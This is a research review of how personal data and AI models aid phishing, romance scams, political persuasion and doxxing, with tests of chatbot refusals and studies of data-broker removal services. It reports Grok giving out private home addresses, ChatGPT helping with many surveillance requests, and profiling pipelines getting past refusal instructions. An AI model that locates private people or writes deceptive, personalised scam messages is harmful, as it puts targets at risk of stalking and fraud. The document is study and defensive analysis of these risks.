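A personal fact can make a message more credible, meaning that the recipient is more likely to believe it comes from its stated sender. It can also make the message more persuasive, meaning that the recipient finds its reasons more convincing. Phishing depends mainly on credibility. An email that appears to come from the payroll office doesn't need a persuasive argument, because employees already have good reason to do what payroll asks.

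A detail makes a sender more credible if a stranger would be unlikely to know it. Suppose that 10 of every 100 unexpected emails are genuine and the rest are fraudulent. Half of the genuine senders mention the recipient's current project, but only 1% of fraudsters know enough to do so. On average, five genuine emails and 0.9 fraudulent ones will mention the project, so an email that mentions it has about an 85% chance of being genuine. If AI agents let half of the fraudsters mention it too, that chance falls to 10%, the same as for any unexpected email, and the detail is no longer evidence that the sender is genuine. People who still trust such details are assuming that strangers can't easily find them, which may no longer be true.

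Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, looked at which details have this effect. They asked 180 working Americans for their employer, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o used these to write phishing emails at four levels of detail, from the workplace alone up to the coworker and the project. Participants knew the emails were simulated. They rated each one from 0 to 100 for how convincing it was and chose what they would do with it.

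Each extra level of detail raised the rating by 2.4 points and the odds of choosing to open the link by 28%. Going up three levels, from the least detailed email to the most detailed, therefore adds about seven points and roughly doubles the odds (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). Emails from a named person who mentioned the coworker did better than emails from a department, but the model had chosen the senders, so other differences between the emails may explain part of the gap.

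Participants became suspicious when a personal detail was wrong or vague, or when the email asked for something that their workplace would have handled through another channel. Francia and colleagues had obtained every fact from the participants, so the mistakes came from how the model used those facts. A fraudster using a broker's list would also have the list's errors. An email that mentions a job the recipient left two years ago is probably less convincing than one that mentions no job.

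Relationships may be the most valuable facts for phishing. *An LLM Agent-Based Framework for Whaling Countermeasures* (Miyamoto, Iimura and Michishita, 2026) cites an experiment by Jagatic in which phishing emails that appeared to come from a friend succeeded more than four times as often as ordinary ones. The experiment predates language models by well over a decade. The attackers only needed to know who the target's friends were, and people-search sites list relatives and associates for much of the US population. However, the friendships in the experiment came from social networks. A broker's "associate" may be someone who once shared an address with the target, and a message in that person's name might only cause confusion.

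A phishing message can also suit its readers without using facts about any individual. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing simulations, includes a trial on 7,225 undergraduates in which a warning about course registration drew clicks from 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all the emails tested. A list of the university's students would have been enough to target that warning, as it was for the experts' email in the 2024 trial.

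In the university trial of 2026, people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often. Czybik and colleagues could not randomise the amount of public information, so other differences between the groups may explain the result. It may also be that people with long public records are used to strangers knowing about their work, while someone who posts little may be more impressed by a correct detail. If so, private people whose details are available mainly from brokers could be more vulnerable to phishing that uses those details.

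### Scam conversations that last a week

Romance scams depend on trust that builds over weeks, so a single email is a poor model of them. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told volunteers that they would chat with two people for seven days. One partner was a trained human, and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that imitated the delays and small mistakes of human texting. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

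Of the 22 volunteers who finished, about ten (46%) did what the AI asked and about four (18%) did what the human asked. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called it "almost addictive".

The sample is very small, and the AI recommended a productivity tool while the human partner recommended a puzzle game, so some people may have preferred the AI's app. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and may have been worse at this than people who do it under threat for months. Even so, the result suggests that patience and constant attention, which a machine can provide at almost no expense, matter a lot in this kind of fraud.

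Neither partner used a purchased profile, because the volunteers shared personal details as they chatted. Workers in Southeast Asian scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations. Their managers then decided whether the person was worth more time. A broker's file could save some of this work, especially the screening, but it would probably add little to what a lonely person tells an attentive listener over several weeks.

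The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from these scam operations. In one division of about 300, 87% of the staff made the first contacts and built up trust, all by text. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards mentioned using ChatGPT, mostly to translate, polish and draft replies. Senior staff still handled the final stage, in which victims hand over money. Insiders said the compounds had not automated more of the conversations because trafficked workers were still cheaper than the models.

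### Arguments fitted to the reader

In political persuasion, unlike in phishing, a correct fact about the target can only help the persuader choose a better argument. Someone who has agreed to debate a policy doesn't need to decide whether the other party is who they claim to be, so the fact isn't needed as evidence of identity.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated social and political questions online for about ten minutes, against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with a proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows the change in the odds that a participant ended in greater agreement with the opponent, compared with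 debates against a human who had none of these facts.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with the facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without the facts | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with the facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% increase in odds means that, excluding ties, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than a human about 64% of the time (1.812 ÷ 2.812). This comparison changes both the debater and the data, so measuring what the facts contributed requires comparing GPT-4 with and without them.

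The original article reported that this difference, too, was statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error. The p-value is 0.07 instead of 0.04. The facts raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. If that estimate is right, GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time, but the data are also compatible with no advantage.

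This confusion already appears in other work. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, gives 81.2% as the advantage over a persuader without personal data but omits that this persuader was human. The study also personalised the text in all its AI conditions, so it could not test whether personalisation helped.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that personalisation had a small effect. In the study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale. Personalisation moved their ratings by an extra 0.43 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none of the three methods tried added more than one point. A basic instruction to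 be as persuasive as possible moved ratings by 8.34 points, so personalisation added about 5% to that. Asking the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points, more than five times as much as personalisation. However, the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

The models in this study had better information about each participant than most brokers could sell. They received the participant's starting opinion and a written explanation of it, and some methods also gave them nine demographic and political facts. The explanation is probably especially useful because it shows which objections the model has to answer.

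The two studies don't contradict each other, since the corrected interval from Salvi and colleagues is wide enough to include an effect as small as the one in the British study. If the effects do differ, the format may be part of the reason. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage of its debates, so picking the right argument in advance might have mattered a good deal. The British conversations averaged seven turns, and some models made more than 25 checkable claims in one conversation. A model with that much room can try several arguments and respond to what the person says, which is a kind of personalisation that requires no data collected beforehand. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* had suggested the opposite, that personal data might help more in a conversation than in a single message.

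The outcome a study measures also matters. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones, across studies with 1,788 participants in total. But people can find a message persuasive without changing their minds or acting on it. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) therefore treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes, and notes that changing a chatbot's style has altered trust and empathy without consistently altering donations.

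In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg measured donations directly. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 people, participants read six charity appeals and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some suited a person with the opposite traits, and the rest were generic. People wrote half the appeals and a model wrote the other half.

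In the first experiment, personalised appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, personalised appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic appeals received 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The model's appeals raised slightly more than the human ones in both experiments, and the size of this advantage did not depend on whether the appeals were personalised.

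Appeals fitted to the wrong person could be less persuasive than generic ones. In the second experiment, readers rated the model's mismatched appeals 4.55 out of 7 for persuasiveness, compared with 4.94 for its generic appeals. Correctly matched appeals scored 4.93, so accurate targeting gave no advantage on this measure. However, Caffier and colleagues reversed every trait at once, and a broker's mistakes would usually be milder.

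*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) also found no benefit from personalisation. Parents read a letter about climate change from either an imagined future child or an unspecified future person. The two letters had similar effects on support for climate policies and on donations. However, neither worked better than a plain factual text, and personalisation is unlikely to show much benefit when the underlying message has no effect.

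### Getting the conversation started

All of these experiments paid people to read or debate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot that could draw on a summary of the user's preferences from the AI they already used. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally.

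The hidden campaign shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation on the subject shifted another group's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the corresponding shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points.

In the hidden-persuasion group, 40% of users never saw the policy mentioned, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot. If the campaign affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

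Velez and colleagues did not compare personalised with generic arguments, so their trial can't show what personal data add. But it suggests a limit on political manipulation, which is that even a stranger with a detailed file on someone still has to get that person to talk about the subject. Fraudsters avoid this problem because an email from a supposed relative or employer gives the target a reason to reply. The experiments therefore give more reason to worry about the use of personal data in impersonation than in political argument.

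### Sold facts and posted facts

None of these trials compared facts from a broker with facts from the open web. The next table shows what information the writers had and whether brokers sell the same kind.

| Trial | Facts available to the writer | Source | Sold by brokers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Projects, interests, colleagues | Web search and sign-up form | Rarely |
| Czybik and colleagues | Whatever five search results contained | Web search | Partly, such as an employer |
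| Francia and colleagues | Employer, job, coworker, project | Participants | Employer and job title; rarely the rest |
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic facts | Participants | Yes, though often as guesses |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions, reasons and demographic facts | Participants | Demographic facts only |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Participants | Yes, though often as guesses |

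The persuasion trials used many of the same traits as marketing lists, but participants reported the traits themselves, so the data were mostly correct. Targeting based on brokers' guesses about religion or politics would presumably work no better. The small gains in these trials are therefore a reasonable upper limit for the same traits bought from a broker.

The limit doesn't apply to everything brokers sell. No trial gave a persuader a list of people with gambling habits, bad credit or early dementia and measured how much money it could extract from them. Using such a list to choose victims is different from using personal data to choose an argument, and the mail-fraud prosecutions suggest that choosing victims this way works.

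A trial comparing broker data with facts from the open web would need the same writer to produce four versions of an email: one generic, one with broker data, one with web facts and one with both. If web facts produced a 10% click rate and broker data raised it to 12%, the trial would need about 3,800 recipients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 15,000 people in total, twice as many as in the university trial.

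### Harms that researchers may not test

Ethics boards allow researchers to deceive participants within limits. In the 2024 phishing trial, a university ethics board let Heiding and colleagues hide the purpose of the emails as long as they explained it afterwards. The board that approved the romance-scam study required the risk to be no greater than that of everyday online messaging. Gressel and colleagues kept the chats platonic, screened volunteers for severe distress, monitored the messages and never asked for money. Their 46% is therefore the rate at which participants installed a free app, and few people would hand over their savings as readily. The screening also excluded some of the people real scammers target.

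Even ordinary phishing tests can cause problems. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) describes a 15-month trial with 14,733 employees in which the company cancelled a fake email from the chief executive because it was causing confusion. Francia and colleagues decided not to send their emails to real inboxes because the messages would have named actual coworkers and projects. The most realistic uses of personal data are therefore the hardest to measure, and studies of deception that uses detailed personal data have had to rely more on what people say they would do.

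Experiments can't test intimidation, because no ethics board would let a researcher send someone a threat with their home address and the name of their child's school, or have an AI agent harass a volunteer for months. Personal data is still likely to matter a great deal in intimidation. An address makes a threat more credible, just as a coworker's name does for a phishing email, and someone making a threat doesn't have to persuade the victim of anything else.

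Evidence about these harms has to come from cases such as Brett Dadig's. These cases have no comparison group, so nobody can measure how much more afraid the women he stalked were because he knew where they worked.

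## Tests of whether AI models refuse to locate or profile people

Developers can train a chatbot to decline when someone asks where a private person lives. Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (December 2025) that Grok, xAI's chatbot, hardly ever declined. Reporters at the technology site Futurism entered the names of 33 people who were not public figures into the free web version and asked for their addresses.

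Grok immediately gave a correct, current home address in response to ten requests. It gave a former home address for seven and a correct work address for four. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often as a list of people with similar names. It refused one request outright. These counts add up to 34, so at least one answer must fit two descriptions. Many answers also included phone numbers, email addresses or relatives' addresses that the reporters had not asked for.

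The reporters could tell a current address from an old one, so they presumably chose people whose addresses they could check. We can't tell from such a sample how often Grok would succeed for Americans in general. The tally may also understate how useful the lists of similar names are to a stalker, who often knows roughly how old his target is and where she used to live. Someone who knows only the name could easily pick the wrong house.

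Grok cited a data broker as the source for some of its answers, so this test is one of the few direct demonstrations of an AI system passing on a broker's listing. Dupré argues that Grok contributed by sorting through crowded listing sites and comparing them with social media, workplace pages and school records. Futurism did not time a person doing the same searches, so it is unclear how much work Grok saved.

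ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined comparable requests and cited privacy, though Dupré doesn't say how many names the reporters tested with these chatbots. xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

Grok reportedly made at least one more disclosure in February 2026, when it gave out a performer's legal name and birth date. The AI Incident Database lists this as *Incident 1443*, apparently the same case that 404 Media covered. Impersonation accounts and stolen content under the legal name reportedly appeared afterwards. The entry relies on a single news report. If the report is accurate, nobody had asked Grok for the name or birth date, so training the model to refuse requests for private details might not have prevented the disclosure.

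### Asking where to look

In January 2026 Sherman asked four other chatbots (Gemini 3 Flash, ChatGPT running GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI) whether they could provide someone's home address. All four declined, but the question named nobody, so none of them could have supplied an address. Futurism's requests were a harder test because they included names.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else a person might find an address. Gemini named several people-search sites and described public records that contain addresses. ChatGPT described the same kinds of sources and warned that people-search listings are often out of date. It named no sites at first, but named ten brokers when Sherman asked for a list. Both chatbots added that using an address to stalk or harass someone is illegal.

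Sherman preferred ChatGPT's first answer because a user had to ask another question to get the names of the sites. That is a very small obstacle, and Sherman acknowledges that a search engine would reveal the same sites. Refusing to name them would also make it harder for a woman to remove her address from people-search sites, since the list Gemini gave Sherman would tell her which ones to contact.

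### Refusals with and without web search

*Profiling for Pennies* reports the most detailed refusal rates, although the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers asked each system to profile the same 30 consenting computer scientists from a name and an affiliation. They counted a refusal whenever the system declined to answer. The table shows the results for five models, and a dash marks combinations the researchers did not report.

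| Model | No search | Web search | Search with extra reasoning | Developer's own research agent | Researchers' pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | – | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 0% | 0% | – | 30% |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – |
| Qwen3 Coder | 97% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 0% | – | – | – |

Qwen3 Coder's refusal rate fell from 97% to zero when it had web access. Without search, a model knows almost nothing about an ordinary computer scientist, and a reply that it has no information about the person would presumably count as declining to answer. The models that did answer without search mostly made things up, and none of the facts that GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 supplied were correct. Some of the refusals may therefore have been admissions of ignorance, so the fall does not necessarily show that web access disabled the model's safety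 training.

The systems with ordinary web search, with or without extra reasoning, refused none of about 300 requests. That may be reasonable for the people in this test, because conference organisers, students and employers often look up researchers' jobs and papers. The refusal rate also doesn't measure what a model would have withheld. If a model had described a scientist's career but declined to give a home address, the response would still have been recorded as an answer.

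Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate varied most with the setting. Google's research agent, which runs on the model, refused all 30 requests, but the model refused only one of the 30 in the researchers' pipeline. The agent's refusals probably came from something Google had added to it, such as an instruction or a filter. If so, neither test alone would have shown both the protection in Google's product and how rarely the model refused without it.

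GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern. With web search, it never refused a direct request, but it refused nine of the 30 requests in the pipeline. The pipeline therefore did not consistently suppress refusals, and a refusal rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another. In a separate trial with 30 volunteers from varied occupations, the pipeline ran on GPT-4.1, which never refused.

The researchers also gave the models a standing instruction to refuse privacy-invading tasks, and tested it on 389 to 586 operations at each of four stages of profiling. The instruction blocked nothing except at the reasoning stage, where it stopped GPT-4o in 6.9% of 510 operations, or about 35. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers also counted badly formatted output as a success for the defence.

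The instruction failed because a profiling agent's work consists of small, ordinary operations. A model may have to judge whether a search result is relevant, extract facts from a page or decide which of two dates is more recent. Students, librarians and market researchers need the same operations. The invasion of privacy becomes visible only when the collected information is seen together, and it may not all appear in any single operation.

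Lermen and colleagues' agent also met little resistance when it matched names to nine of 33 scientists in redacted interviews. According to The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes*, the researchers took no special steps to get past the model's safeguards.

### ChatGPT's answers in spring 2026

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* tested newer models. Between March and May 2026, the researchers used ChatGPT's public website without logging in, as a first-time visitor would. They made 55 plain requests for help with surveillance, and ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 (60%).

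Few of these requests resembled a search for one person's address. ChatGPT helped with six of seven requests about physical infrastructure such as camera networks, all four that combined several kinds of surveillance, two of seven about automated monitoring, and four of 11 about disinformation and censorship. It also helped with 17 of the remaining 26, which involved profiling or locating individuals, inferring private traits, or writing surveillance software.

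The researchers chose the requests to cover a wide range of harms, and they warn that the results don't estimate how ChatGPT would respond to a representative sample of requests. The published examples are mostly explanations, designs and code, so a user would still have to find the target. The researchers think ChatGPT helps mainly by combining scattered technical information and adapting it to the user's situation, but they did not compare it with an ordinary web search.

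Only one person judged the answers, but an automated classifier produced a similar figure, labelling 57.4% of them harmful. Some answers were hard to categorise. One began by declining to help identify or suppress political dissidents, then described how a government could use cameras, phone records and social media to find protest organisers. Counting phrases such as "I can't help with" would have classified this answer as a refusal.

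OpenAI does not disclose which model the public website uses, so other researchers cannot repeat the test on the same system. Developers also change their models often, so a result from May might no longer hold.

These tests suggest that most leading chatbots refuse requests for home addresses, where refusal matters least because people-search sites already sell them cheaply. An agent adds more when the useful facts are scattered across many pages. In *Profiling for Pennies*, the models with ordinary web search answered every request for a profile compiled from such facts, although Google's research agent refused every one. No test put both kinds of request to the same model about the same private people, so differences between models and targets could explain part of the contrast.

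### What developers forbid

The developers' written rules are stricter than these results suggest. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, users may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information" without those individuals' authorization. The rule applies whatever the user's purpose, so taken literally it could prohibit a tenant from investigating a landlord as well as a stalker from investigating a former partner. Its scope depends largely on whether an address that anyone can find on a free website is still "private", a word the policies do not define.

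Anthropic puts more weight on purpose. Its *Usage Policy* forbids users from unmasking people, locating them from pseudonymous activity or compiling dossiers on them "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". It also forbids tracking someone's movements or online activity without consent, including through data others have already collected. Journalism and authorized security research are exempt unless they serve a forbidden purpose. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

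Anthropic also prohibits users from combining personal data into profiles for sale without the person's awareness and agreement, but only when they do so "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". A broker that used Claude to add shopping interests to a marketing list might not break that clause, though it could break others.

Anthropic's examples for agents go further. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits users from having an agent build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", whether or not the purpose is harmful. The latter term could describe nearly everything in the dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent wrote.

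The December 2024 version of Google's generative AI policy prohibited tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Gemini told Sherman that it could not provide or search for private people's home addresses.

xAI had banned doxxing well before Futurism's test. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), effective that January, told users not to use the service for stalking, "doxing" or violating a person's privacy. The current rules, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), contain much the same prohibitions under the company's new name. On paper, then, Grok's users faced roughly the same ban as everyone else's. The difference in Futurism's test came from how the chatbots behaved.

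Developers describe how their models handle requests to locate or profile people, and how they tested this, in documents called system cards or model cards. Dupré found that Grok's model card described filters for certain classes of harmful request but did not list requests for personal information among them. xAI had apparently forbidden its users to dox people but given less attention to stopping the model from helping users do so.

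OpenAI's February 2025 system card for its deep research agent went further and treated the gathering of scattered personal details as a risk in itself. To measure that risk properly, a developer would have to test the finished product with its search tools switched on and report how often it gives a private person's address, how often it compiles a profile, and how often it turns away people with good reasons to ask.

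### Good reasons to look someone up

Many people have legitimate reasons to locate or profile someone. Process servers need current addresses to deliver court papers. Someone meeting a stranger from a dating app may want to verify the stranger's name and job. Journalists investigate people who would rather be left alone, and some now use AI for this. In August 2026, Indicator, a publication for online investigators, featured people with no coding skills who use AI to build tools for their own work.

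Security teams also profile people with permission, to find out what an attacker could learn about an organisation. In *OSINT Clinic* (2024), people learning to do these assessments ran into ChatGPT's restrictions, and one complained that its answers were sometimes too general to be useful. Another had asked ChatGPT whether the investigation was staying within ethical limits, and a blanket refusal would have prevented it from giving that advice too.

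The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026) encouraged readers to use Gemini and ChatGPT to check what a stranger could find out about them. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) suggests having an agent routinely warn people about what a post might reveal before they publish it.

In the audits for *Profiling for Pennies*, three-quarters of the volunteers found information that someone had published without their consent, and the researchers helped some of them get the original pages taken down. To find this information, the agent had to carry out the same investigation that a stalker would want. A chatbot usually can't tell whether the person asking about Marisol Vance is Marisol Vance. A company could verify users' identities before offering an audit, but it would then have to collect more personal data from people already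 worried about how much is in circulation.

Advice for victims has a similar problem, because an explanation of how a tracking app works can help one person remove it from her phone and another person install it. Mehrotra (2026), in *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers*, advises people dealing with spyware, tracking or shared accounts to get human help before trusting a chatbot's safety advice. An experienced advocate can ask about the relationship and notice when an account doesn't make sense, while a chatbot can ask the same questions but must rely on what the user says.

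Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests for private people's addresses, and 100 come from users who intend harm. If it refuses 90 of those 100 and one in ten of the others, it will turn away 990 honest users, or 11 for each dangerous user it refuses. Assuming it catches 90% of dangerous users is also optimistic, since a stalker can claim to be a process server.

Refusing some honest users to stop stalkers may still be worthwhile, because wrongly helping can do far more harm than wrongly refusing. A process server who is refused loses a few minutes and turns to a professional database, while a stalker who is helped may arrive at someone's home. This argument is strongest for home addresses, which few people need from a chatbot. It is weaker for broader questions about someone's past, where the honest user may have no good alternative. Even the volunteers who had just read dossiers about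 themselves disagreed about whether assistants should usually refuse.

A chatbot can sometimes meet a user's legitimate need without giving out the sensitive fact. Someone checking whether a date really works at the hospital he mentioned doesn't need his home address. ChatGPT offered to help Sherman write a message asking the person directly for contact details, and suggested a lawyer, process server or licensed investigator for legal matters. These answers would satisfy many honest users but would be of little use to someone the target is avoiding.

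### Closing accounts and limiting tools

Developers can also look for misuse across a whole account. One request to summarise someone's social media page is unremarkable, but 500 requests about different people in one afternoon suggest a fraudster or a harassment campaign. Anthropic may warn users it suspects, slow their access or suspend them. OpenAI also monitors use of its services, and users can appeal if they think it has made a mistake.

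In February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that it attributed to China. The operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool meant to find human-rights protests on social media and report on them to the Chinese authorities. They had also used it to write sales pitches and translate protest announcements, so OpenAI had plenty of activity to examine. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites this case as evidence that developers can disrupt misuse, but notes that little is public about whether automated filters detected the operation.

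A stalker who wants one woman's new address leaves a much smaller trace than someone searching for hundreds of people. He may need only one conversation to find it, and he will still have the address if the company closes his account the next day. Refusal therefore matters more against someone with one target, while account monitoring is better suited to people with many. Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy, because the company has to examine what they ask, including what victims write about the abuse they are trying to escape.

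A developer could limit a model's tools without guessing what the user intends, for example by stopping the search tool from opening people-search listings or by removing home addresses from results before the model sees them. In *Profiling for Pennies*, GPT-4o's ability to profile the scientists depended heavily on the search tool, which raised the share of correct facts it gave about them from zero to 71%.

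If a developer blocked people-search sites, an AI agent could still find the same address in property records, old newsletters or a copy on another site. The block would also hinder people trying to find their own listings. The profiling experiments did not compare results with and without these sites, but a developer could easily do so by switching the block on and off in its own search tool.

None of these measures gives a developer much control over an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter to remove its refusals. When people run the model on their own computers, no company sees the requests or has an account to close. Running it locally is also cheap. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer online surveys, reports that commercial agents cost about five cents to $1.81 per completed survey, while the only extra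 cost of running open-weight models locally was electricity. The university phishing trial had already shown that models on local machines could research recipients and write to them.

However, a model that is willing to profile people may not be able to do it accurately. DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, never refused to profile the scientists, but fewer than 3% of the facts it gave with web search were correct, so most of its answers would have misled a stalker. Qwen3 Coder, also open-weight, was right only 8% of the time with ordinary search but 78% of the time inside the researchers' pipeline. Better software around the model closed much of the gap between willingness and ability, and newer models have probably narrowed the rest.

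A model altered to remove its refusals still needs a source of personal information. Someone who runs one at home may need an account with a search service, which could limit suspicious use, and a subscription to any people-search site that charges. These companies can refuse a customer regardless of the model used. At present, though, people-search sites rarely check buyers seriously, so buying an address may be easier than removing a model's refusals.

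## Measurements of opt-out requests and paid removal services

People who don't want a people-search site to sell their address can ask it to stop, a request called an opt-out. They usually have to find their own listing on the site, then fill in a form or send an email, and sometimes prove who they are. Every site has its own procedure. Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* describes sites that ask for a driving-licence number, and others that require access to an old email account the person no longer uses.

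A broker that accepts the request can delete the record or suppress it, which means keeping the data but no longer selling or displaying it. Suppression may last longer than deletion. If a broker erases everything it has on Marisol Vance, the invented woman whose records illustrated identity resolution, it also erases her opt-out request. When it next buys a voter file or another broker's records that include her, it will treat her as a new person and sell her data again.

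A broker that keeps a suppression list of people who have opted out can check each new batch of data against it, but the check works only if the software matches the new record to the person on the list. If a woman opted out as Marisol Vance of Alder Court and the new record is for Marisol Reed of Quarry Road, the broker may publish her new address even though it is honouring her request. Consumer Reports warns that listings sometimes reappear within weeks or months.

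Under California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business has 15 business days to honor a request to stop selling someone's data and may not demand proof of identity first. For a deletion request, it must verify the person's identity and has 45 days to reply. The law exempts public government records, which supply much of what people-search sites display. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) points out that the deletion right also covers only data that a business collected from the person. Brokers get most of their data elsewhere. The newer state law that created DROP, a platform for sending one request to every registered broker, goes further.

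### How many listings disappear

Removal services charge a fee to find a customer's listings and send opt-out requests. Consumer Reports tested seven of them on 13 people-search sites between May and September 2023 and published the results in August 2024. It recruited 32 volunteers in California and New York and assigned four to each service. Staff sent requests by hand for the other four volunteers. The testers then checked the sites directly after a week, a month and four months.

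| Method | Annual price | Listings gone after a week | Listings gone after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests by hand | None | 70% | 70% |
| Optery | $249 | 52% | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 59% | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 38% | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 16% | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 13% | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 2% | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 0% | 4% |

The paid services removed 117 of 332 listings, or 35%. Manual opt-out requests removed 33 of 47, or 70%. (One passage in the report mentions three more manual removals after a month, but the report's totals add up only without them.) After four months, every volunteer still had a listing on at least one of the 13 sites.

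More expensive services did not reliably remove more listings. The volunteers had about 12 listings each, so EasyOptOuts removed about eight per customer at $2.60 per listing, while Optery removed about the same number at $31 per listing. Confidently's customers would have paid around $250 for each listing removed. These figures exclude any listings the services removed from sites outside the test.

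Four customers per service is a very small sample, and the design may have favoured the manual requests. Staff had already searched the 13 sites, so they probably knew exactly which pages to report. The services had only a name, current address and date of birth, and nobody answered their follow-up questions. On the other hand, Consumer Reports excluded people with very common surnames, who would have been harder for anyone to find. Optery, which sells one of the services but had the best result of the seven, called the test well intentioned but poorly designed and misleading.

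About 36% of the Californians' listings disappeared, compared with 43% of the New Yorkers', although California had a general privacy law at the time and New York did not. The groups were small, but a strong effect from California's law would probably have shown up.

The testers did not recheck listings after they disappeared, so the percentages don't measure how many came back. In a Privacy Guides forum thread titled *Consumer Reports*, someone who worked on the test attributed this to limited time and money. The same person said that listings do multiply again, but that deleted ones had mostly stayed deleted over periods as short as the test.

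*Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), the largest academic study, came a year later. In it, 71 people, mostly students, each used Optery, Kanary, Mozilla Monitor or Incogni for a month. After 30 days, the services had removed an average of 48.2% of a customer's records. Incogni removed the most, at 76.6%, and Kanary the least, at 23.4%.

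That average is higher than Consumer Reports' 35%, but it comes from the services' own status reports. He and colleagues also had to combine "removed" with "not found", because Optery doesn't separate them, so a broker that never had the customer's data could count as a success. One of the researchers subscribed to all four services and confirmed that the records they reported as removed were gone. That is some reassurance, but it covers only one person.

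In the same study, 25 participants checked whether the records their removal service had found were about them. They recognised 41.1% of the records as their own, said 30.7% were about somebody else, and could not tell with the remaining 28.2%. Incogni had the highest removal rate in the study, but its customers could not take part in this check because the service doesn't show them the records, so the share of its removals that were about the right people is unknown.

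If the services removed customers' records and other people's records at the same rate, about 20% of the records they found would both belong to the customer and be gone after a month (0.411 × 0.482). Counting every doubtful record as the customer's would raise this to 33%. The other removed records would belong to strangers with similar names.

A long list of brokers doesn't guarantee that a service will find many records. Kanary claimed to cover 317 brokers, the most of the four services, but found an average of only 14.6 records per customer. He et al. compared the broker lists of ten services. The lists covered 1,759 brokers in total, but only ten brokers were on every list. Someone who wanted broad coverage would need several subscriptions.

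There seems to be no newer test of this kind. *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), a broker study updated in November, cites He and colleagues for the performance of paid services and lists no later test.

### Whether brokers answer

Removal services depend on brokers to act on their requests, but two studies from the University of California, Irvine, suggest that many brokers don't reply. For the first, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one researcher requested a copy of their own personal data from 454 registered brokers. The law required an answer within 45 days, but 195 of the brokers (43%) never answered.

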